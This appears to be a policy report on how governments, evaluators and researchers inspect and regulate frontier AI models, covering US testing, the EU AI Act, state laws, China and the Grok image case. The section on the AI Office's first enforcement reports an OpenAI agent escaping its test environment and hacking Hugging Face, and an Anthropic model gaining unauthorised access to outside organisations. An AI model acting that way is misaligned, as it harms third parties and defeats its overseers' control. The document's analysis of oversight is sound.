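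The exemption is hard to defend as a way of reducing risk. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, so nobody can withdraw it as Anthropic could withdraw Fable on the day the government ordered it to. Yet the framework, as reported, would not cover Muse Spark Open. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, provided the model is capable enough to be dangerous, because testing afterwards comes too late to stop people getting copies. Supporters of the exemption can say that anyone may test an open model after release without asking permission, and CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025.

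The government has published test results on closed models before. In late 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart released joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The public heard about CAISI's tests of Fable's safeguards from Anthropic, which reported that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may well be right, but readers can't tell from that phrase how many attacks its researchers tried or how many succeeded.

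Early access is also narrower than full inspection. Anthropic's four commitments cover models and safeguards but do not mention training data or internal activity.

Official policy on open models remained unsettled after the August meeting. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the technology strategy the White House published later that month lists AI among 15 critical areas but does not mention open weights, and that a separate White House plan for AI was still due. In November Amodei proposed making outside tests compulsory.

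### A discovery the public cannot check

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The three bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption that keeps sensitive information safe. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

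Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

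Most of this secrecy is easy to defend. Publishing the methods would give them to attackers, and the companies can't wait a few weeks for a fix before publishing them, because replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Even naming the algorithm would show rival researchers where to look. The name would also help a hospital decide which systems to replace first, but the advice to move to the new standards is the same whichever algorithm is weak.

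There is less reason to hide the dates. Publishing them would show how long the companies and officials had known before anyone warned the public, and an attacker could use them for little more than guessing which unreleased model made the discovery.

Consulting the government also creates a possible conflict of interest. The NSA protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it could gain from a delay in repairing a weakness that only it and two companies know about. Nothing suggests that it wanted a delay here, and it urged a faster move to the new standards. But the public has to take this partly on trust.

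The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent. But people with a direct stake still had to guess whether they were affected. Bitcoin, for example, uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and The Rupture Brief pointed out that the statement leaves open whether the weaknesses affect it.

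### How much has to stay secret

Confidential inspection can go deeper than public inspection, because the developer doesn't have to worry that a rival or an attacker will read the results. It works only if the inspectors are competent and honest, and the public usually can't check either. The Pentagon's memorandum shows the danger. Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude was the basis for severe penalties, and the government backed away from the claim only after Anthropic had sued and the evidence came before a judge. A smaller company might not have been able to afford the lawsuit. The case also put on record how the Pentagon tests Claude, which the public had little other way to learn.

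A government can keep a dangerous detail secret and still publish who tested a model, for how long and with what access, and whether the developer fixed the faults. It could also publish how serious a bypass is without describing it. Anthropic has proposed scoring bypasses on four measures: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find them. If the Commerce Department had published such scores in June, outside experts could have judged whether the bypass justified withdrawing Fable. Companies would probably dispute the scores, but they would have specific claims to respond to, which they lack now.

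Secrecy can also have an end date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Changing the internet's encryption will take much longer, but Anthropic and OpenAI could promise to publish once critical systems have moved to the new standards. Their statement includes no date or condition for publication. In the meantime, members of Congress with security clearance could examine the evidence, though they would need technical staff to understand much of it.

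Even very good confidential testing would leave many users' questions unanswered, because the government has concentrated on hacking and other threats to national security. CAISI could spend a month attacking Fable's safeguards without checking whether it gives the correct paracetamol dose for a child. There is no security reason to keep dosing errors secret. A health regulator that wanted to investigate them would need its own legal right to inspect the model, because it could not use Anthropic's promises to the national-security agencies.

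## Legal rights to inspect and to order changes

The European Union's 2024 AI Act comes closest to giving regulators a legal right to inspect models and order changes. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The rules bind any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

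### Who gets which documents

*Article 53* of the Act requires developers to write three documents, each for a different group of readers, and to have a policy for obeying EU copyright law.

| Document | Who may see it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design, training, testing, origin of the data, computing and energy use |
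| Documentation for downstream companies | Companies that want to build the model into their products | What the model can and cannot do, and how to integrate it |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | Types, rough amounts and main sources of data |

The vendor of the dosing chatbot would get the second document, and a hospital that only buys the product would get the third. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lets developers report the amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For web text, developers list the top 10 per cent of sites by the amount collected. An examiner could find out that a model was trained on a particular medical website, but not which pages were used or whether one of them gave a wrong dose.

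While the EU was still drafting the Act, Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch complained that it did not specify which technical details companies had to open, or to whom. They wanted independent researchers to have access to clearly defined layers of information, according to Utrecht University's *UU researchers advise government on regulation of ChatGPT and other generative AI*. The final Act specifies both, but it does not let independent researchers request the technical documentation.

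Developers of open-source models don't have to write the first two documents. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and information on the architecture and usage, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because its licence restricts companies that sell access to it. The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm). The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

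The exemption saves small developers a lot of paperwork, but it is odd that it covers the technical documentation. The authorities would have learned from that documentation how the developer chose and filtered the data, which the published weights don't reveal.

### What the Commission can demand

Under *Article 91*, the Commission can ask a developer for these documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under *Article 92*.

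Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), inspectors evaluating a model may get the source code, the weights and access to the machines that host it. They may also inspect and change the system's internal state while it is answering. The European Commission can ask for all the access that the company's own employees have, and more. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't see what the inspectors test. As written, these powers go much further than the voluntary access that Brundage and colleagues described.

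Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are effectively orders, because a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would be fully effective only for a closed model.

Developers also have rights in this procedure. When the Commission asks for access, it must give its legal basis and reasons, whereas Anthropic said the American order against Fable 5 gave no details of the security concern. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening a case if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law.

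Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use these powers. A university or hospital that suspects a fault can't demand the weights. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes channels through which companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and people who work with a developer can report violations securely. These channels could give the AI Office evidence it would not otherwise have, but the person who complains does not get to see the model.

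### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code. The *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last applying only to the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

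A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the Act and must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Companies that sign the safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each advanced model, covering its risks and safeguards. They must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The public may get a summary of the report. The code gives developers a reason to use outside testers where the Act's wording is vague, but lets them choose who does the testing.

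### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU. Mätzler writes that developers with systemic-risk models got extra questions. The Commission did not identify the recipients, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes, so outsiders could not tell which companies had received no request.

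Two incidents from the summer soon became the main test. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

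OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

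It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, as Euronews noted in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exempts the companies' internal tests. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that exception may not apply when an agent breaks into another company's computers, because nobody planned the break-in as a test. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can inspect the model that customers use but may have to wait to inspect the more capable one in the laboratory until it goes on the market.

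In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. It may prefer not to, since it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These discussions can get a fault corrected quickly, but outsiders learn little about what the AI Office asked for or accepted.

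The AI Office also has few staff, which could limit how much it uses its right to examine weights. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Sixty independent experts, listed on the Commission's page *AI Scientific Panel*, also advise the office. But Uuk describes an open letter warning that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

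### A wrong dose is not a systemic risk

The AI Office would have little reason to assign those 36 people to a fault in paracetamol dosing. The Act's rules on "high-risk" applications provide a separate route, and they may cover the dosing chatbot if it counts as a medical device that needs outside approval. National authorities could then see the vendor's documentation and training data and, as a last resort, its source code. If the vendor lacks the information because another company made the model, the authorities can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

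This is close to the legal right the health regulator lacked in the dosing example, but the EU has postponed it. This year's amendments moved the start date for high-risk systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until then the regulator has to use the older law on medical devices. Member states are also behind schedule. By March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, as 高 notes.

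### Does the Act leave the companies' power untouched?

Hummel objected in 2025 that the Act leaves the power of large technology firms unchanged. This seems right as a description of the market, since the rules for models do not require a company to share its chips, sell its stake in a developer, publish its weights or offer customers a fine-tuning service. The Act also does not give a hospital with only one suitable provider any others to choose from.

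But developers also have power when they can refuse an inspection, and the Act takes some of that power away. Amazon and Google can look closely at Anthropic because they invested in it. The Commission can demand an even closer look without owning any shares, and that right doesn't depend on how many developers there are.

Unlike inspection, ordering a change can do more harm when the market is concentrated. If thousands of European companies build on one model, withdrawing it would hurt them as well as the developer, especially if the few alternatives have the same fault. Officials may therefore settle for a promise to do better. This makes Hummel's objection stronger against the Act's remedies than against its rights of inspection. The first real test will be whether the Commission ever restricts a model that many businesses depend on.

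### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws mainly require developers to publish information. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the largest models must publish a safety framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must also publish a report with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

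Under SB 53, companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. No official can use the law to examine a model's weights or withdraw a model. A risk is "catastrophic" under the law only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so errors that harm one child at a time in different hospitals would not count.

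Outsiders can still check a company's conduct against the framework it has published. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could not have made the accusation if the framework had not been published, but the unclear wording made it hard to prove.

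New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

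The Illinois law could add much to the other two laws, because an auditor can check what a company did as well as what it wrote. How much it adds depends on the standard auditors apply. If they mainly compare a developer's conduct with its own framework, a company that promises little will pass easily. Xu and colleagues point out that disclosures under SB 53 and the EU Act have different recipients and purposes, and a confidential audit is much less likely than publication to trigger the openness trap they describe.

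### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed legislation that would go well beyond the state laws. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block dangerous training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

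David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that rules or regulators serve the regulated industry rather than the public. One reason to worry about this is that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for assessments that would strain a smaller rival. Another is that officials without their own engineers may copy the tests that Anthropic already uses. Making every developer wait 90 days may also help the leading one stay ahead.

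But the proposal would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is an unusual power for a company to seek if it only wants protection. Whether the result amounted to capture would depend on details that a bill could settle, such as whether small developers are exempt, who writes the tests, and whether evaluators can publish a bad result without the company's permission. Evaluators placed inside laboratories could also watch a model before its release, which would close a gap that the EU may have.

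### China gives the state access

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. The provider of a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Inspectors can require the provider to explain where the training data came from, how much there is, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. The provider must also give them technical help.

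An official technical standard from 2024 describes the assessment. Providers check at least 4,000 random items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. They then draw 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must pass. They also test whether the model refuses the questions it should, without refusing too many harmless ones.

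Much of this is political, since the first group of forbidden content includes challenges to the state and to socialist values. But the standard also covers discrimination, privacy and inaccurate answers in medical services. A chatbot that gives the Chinese public advice on drug doses might therefore have that advice tested before launch, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models would require. The measures don't apply to a tool that a hospital uses only internally.

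China's regulator publishes the names of approved AI services, but not the test questions, the scores or the changes it asked for. Since September 2025, providers there have had to add visible labels and hidden marks to AI-generated content. The EU introduced similar duties in August 2026, so users in both places may get the same marks but know very different amounts about the inspection behind them. Chinese law did not require Moonshot to publish the weights of Kimi K3, and the published files don't include whatever the company told the regulator.

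### Trade secrets and source-code clauses

Trade-secret law restricts inspection less than companies' objections suggest. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets allows laws that require disclosure to authorities or the public in the public interest. The AI Act requires officials to keep business secrets confidential. If the Commission fines a developer, the developer may see some documents from other companies only through outside lawyers and experts.

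Publication is harder to require, especially in the United States. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, so the government may owe compensation if it publishes data that a company submitted under a promise of secrecy. xAI made a related argument in its December 2025 lawsuit over AB 2013, another California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A legislature that wants deep access therefore has a good legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to start with confidential inspection.

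Trade agreements can also limit inspection. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each government to demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for letting a company from another member sell its software. Authorities may still demand either for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. A Mexican regulator with evidence of dosing errors could therefore demand an American vendor's code, but a Mexican law that made every foreign vendor hand over its code before selling anything would probably break the agreement.

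The source-code clause in the trans-Pacific agreement known as the CPTPP covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The EU has accepted source-code clauses with Japan and Britain, but it has no such agreement with the United States, where most of the leading closed models come from. In 2023 the US government withdrew its support for a similar clause in talks at the World Trade Organization because it wanted more room to regulate technology companies.

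These trade agreement clauses were written for ordinary software, and it isn't settled whether weights count as source code or as an algorithm. Training data is neither, so a government that wants to find mislabelled doses can ask for the data with much less risk of breaking an agreement. The source code would rarely show where the error began.

### How authorities made X change Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, which it posted publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied a random sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok had produced in 11 days. It estimated that 3 million of the total were sexualised and that around 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

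Authorities responded using existing laws. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so a day later. Both wanted effective safeguards in place before restoring access. California's attorney general opened an investigation and, on 16 January, sent xAI a letter ordering it to stop creating and distributing such images. The European Commission told X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. Later that month, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security.

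On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also promised to block the generation of such images where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February.

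The two countries that blocked Grok did not need to inspect the model, because they controlled the networks their citizens used to reach it. It is hard to say how much their orders contributed to the changes X made, since several governments and the press were also putting pressure on the company. The changes look like filters in the application, because a limit that varies by country or by account is unlikely to be in the weights, and X did not say that it had retrained the model. X can remove such filters as quickly as it can install them.

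Reporters could check the result from outside. Nine Reuters journalists gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) in mid-January, around the time of the announcement, and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) in late January. With so few requests, the fall could easily be chance. The new safeguards often failed in these tests, but the tests can't show how often they failed for ordinary users.

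The campaign group could estimate the scale of the problem because Grok had posted its images publicly. Images that people make privately in the Grok app leave no public record. This has mattered more since 2 December 2026, when the EU banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. To check whether Grok complies with the ban, a regulator would need xAI's records of requests and blocked images, or enough test accounts to try thousands of prompts after every update.

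## Who pays the inspectors and who influences the rules

The Reuters journalists who tested Grok needed neither funding from xAI nor its permission to publish. But they saw only what any user could see, and xAI could have closed their accounts. Evaluators invited by a developer can see much more, though usually on the developer's terms.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and model access. The evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and keep testing over the years. An inspector can have some of these freedoms and lack others. The table shows typical arrangements.

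| Inspector | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides what to publish | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic researcher | Universities, public grants, sometimes companies | The developer, unless the weights are public | The researcher, within any access agreement | The developer or the funder |
| Contracted evaluator | Usually the developer | The developer | The contract settles it | Usually the developer |
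| Government institute | Taxpayers | The developer, or the law | The government | The government, or the developer if access is voluntary |
| Journalist | A news organisation | Nobody, beyond an ordinary account | The editor | The editor, or the developer by closing the account |

In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international test of AI agents. Its researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and contributed to the analysis. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues found a similar division of work in many of the 12 African evaluation projects they studied. Researchers who designed the tests but did not control the computing, funding and model access had at most partial independence. This is partly because the definition of independence includes control over resources,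 but the finding explains why a co-author of an evaluation may be unable to repeat it.

### Industry's share of people, computing and models

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published a study in *Science* on who has the resources for AI research. According to MIT Sloan, Thompson said that academics were being priced out. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Across 20 standard tests, companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62 per cent of the time before 2017 and 91 per cent from 2020.

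The gap has not closed since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from companies and one from a university. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. The research group Epoch AI chooses the notable models by hand, partly for state-of-the-art performance, a criterion that favours developers with a lot of computing power.

These figures show who can build a leading model, which an inspector doesn't need to do. The loss of staff may matter more, because a health regulator examining a dosing chatbot has to hire from the same pool of engineers. The *Science* study recommends that governments secure enough academic capacity to audit industry's models, rather than aim for a particular academic share of research.

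### Company money in universities

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and CVs of all 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 large technology companies. "Any tie" in the table includes a grant, a student fellowship or a past job.

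| Professors | Direct funding, where known | Direct funding, as a share of all | Any tie, where known | Any tie, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

The 84 per cent figure leaves out 119 professors whose history was unclear. The share would be 47 per cent if none of them had a tie and 91 per cent if all of them did. A single internship long ago counts as much as a large current grant. The four universities are among the richest and best connected, so the result doesn't describe academics in general.

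Studies that look at individual papers find much less company money. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that named a company as a funder rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and non-profits funded about five times as many papers as companies did. These are minimum figures, because authors don't always name their funders and companies can provide computing or staff instead of grants.

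Social media research shows how incomplete such disclosures can be. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and found that 49 per cent had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that were covered by the journals' disclosure rules. Only 20 per cent of the articles disclosed such a tie. Ties were unusually common among articles on how people share misinformation and unusually rare among those on how the platforms work.

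That pattern could arise because companies steer scientists away from awkward questions, because people who study misinformation need the platforms' data, or because companies support researchers whose interests already suit them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim to have shown which explanation is correct. The other two studies have the same problem, since companies may fund people who are already prominent. None of the three compares what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about the same product. Researchers could test whether funding has an effect by giving both groups the same model to examine, or by following scientists before and after their first company grant.

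There is more direct evidence of companies influencing their own staff. Reuters reported in 2020 that Google had told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on sensitive subjects. But company ties don't always make research harder to check. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that since 2018, papers with industry authors at five AI conferences have more often documented the details needed to repeat a study than purely academic papers have. It suggests that many of the remaining industry papers may effectively be academic research.

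### Testing that breaks the terms of service

An outside researcher who takes no company money still has to accept the company's terms of service to test a closed model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that leading developers' terms prohibited tests for most of the sensitive flaws, such as producing hate speech. A developer could respond by suing or by closing the researcher's account, often without giving a reason.

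Longpre and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied films and other protected works, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars because it gave no refunds. Other researchers chose milder subjects or shared results only with friends because they feared losing an account they needed for other work. This evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and conversations with colleagues, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is, and it leaves out anyone whom the terms deterred completely.

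Developers have a good reason for these terms, since a criminal's request can look exactly like a researcher's. The terms hardly affect some kinds of inspection. No developer forbids asking for the paracetamol dose for a 20-kilogram child, so a hospital testing a model on such questions is at much less risk than someone testing whether a model helps with weapons.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer researchers a safe harbor consisting of two promises. The legal promise is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules, such as reporting a flaw promptly and usually keeping it confidential for up to 90 days. The technical promise is not to penalise these researchers' accounts. A university or another trusted body could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer an independent appeal after a suspension. The company should not be the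 only judge of good faith, because it could withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

By March 2024, OpenAI had adopted part of the legal promise. After reading a draft of the proposal, it extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. Even a complete safe harbor would not protect researchers from criminal law or give them access to training data or weights.

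US copyright law adds more uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. A 2023 petition requested one for research into bias in generative AI, but the Librarian refused it in October 2024. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from terms of service and account closures, which an exemption could not change. An older exemption still covers good-faith research into security flaws, but not research into bias. Testing a chatbot may still be legal without an exemption, because ordinary prompts might not bypass any lock. The next decision is due in 2027.

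### What invited evaluators agree to

METR, a non-profit evaluation group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's full reasoning, which customers can't see, and answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR accepts free use of models from developers but no payment for evaluations. It still didn't have full control over publication, because it worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its public report. METR told readers about the approval.

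In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that there are already disagreements over what these evaluators may publish, and question whether they will get enough time and information. Several of the group work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they have an interest in demand for it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that both sides agree in advance on access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection, which would make it harder for a developer to narrow access once an evaluator finds something worrying.

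An evaluator contracted for only one visit may still hope to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize their access to future models. This can happen without any threat from the developer, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it, because the report won't show a finding that the evaluator decided not to pursue.

### When influence becomes capture

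Legislators who want to require inspection also depend on developers for information. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, say that regulatory capture occurs only when industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest. By this definition, a lobbyist who fails to change a bill has not captured the legislature, and an engineer who persuades officials to drop a test that doesn't work has not captured them, because the public gains from the change. A bad law that officials wrote without industry influence is not capture either.

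This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, who named 14 different goals for regulation. The researchers also showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in the United States.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
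|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote research that suits them | 10 |
| Information management | Companies publish favourable facts and withhold others | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
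| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |

The numbers record expert opinion and don't measure how well each channel works. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence companies had. Information management depends directly on secrecy. An official who cannot inspect a model has to rely on its developer's description when deciding whether the law should require inspection.

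The experts mostly feared weak rules or none. R Street, a free-market think tank, describes the opposite danger, that established companies will support strict rules because they raise rivals' costs. Both dangers can arise in the same industry. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, since this costs it little and forces competitors to catch up. David Sacks made a similar charge against Dario Amodei's proposals.

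### Lobbying over the European rules

The EU's AI Act is the best-documented case. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves, as *Time* reported the following year. The final Act gave such models separate duties instead of classifying them all as high-risk. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs and a co-founder of the French developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some requirements. One expert told Wei and colleagues that industry accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023.

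The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl made a similar complaint about the Code of Practice in April 2025, reporting that developers had their own workshops with the experts drafting it, while civil-society groups had fewer chances to speak. That July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act. The EU later postponed its rules on high-risk systems. The request may have contributed, but the technical standards companies needed were also late.

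Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for such influence more systematically. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 examples in 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The study is a useful catalogue of methods, but such a claim counts as regulatory capture in Wei and colleagues' sense only if it leads to a harmful policy, which news coverage can rarely prove.

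### Election money and the companies' case

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 American elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports replacing differing state laws with national rules, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

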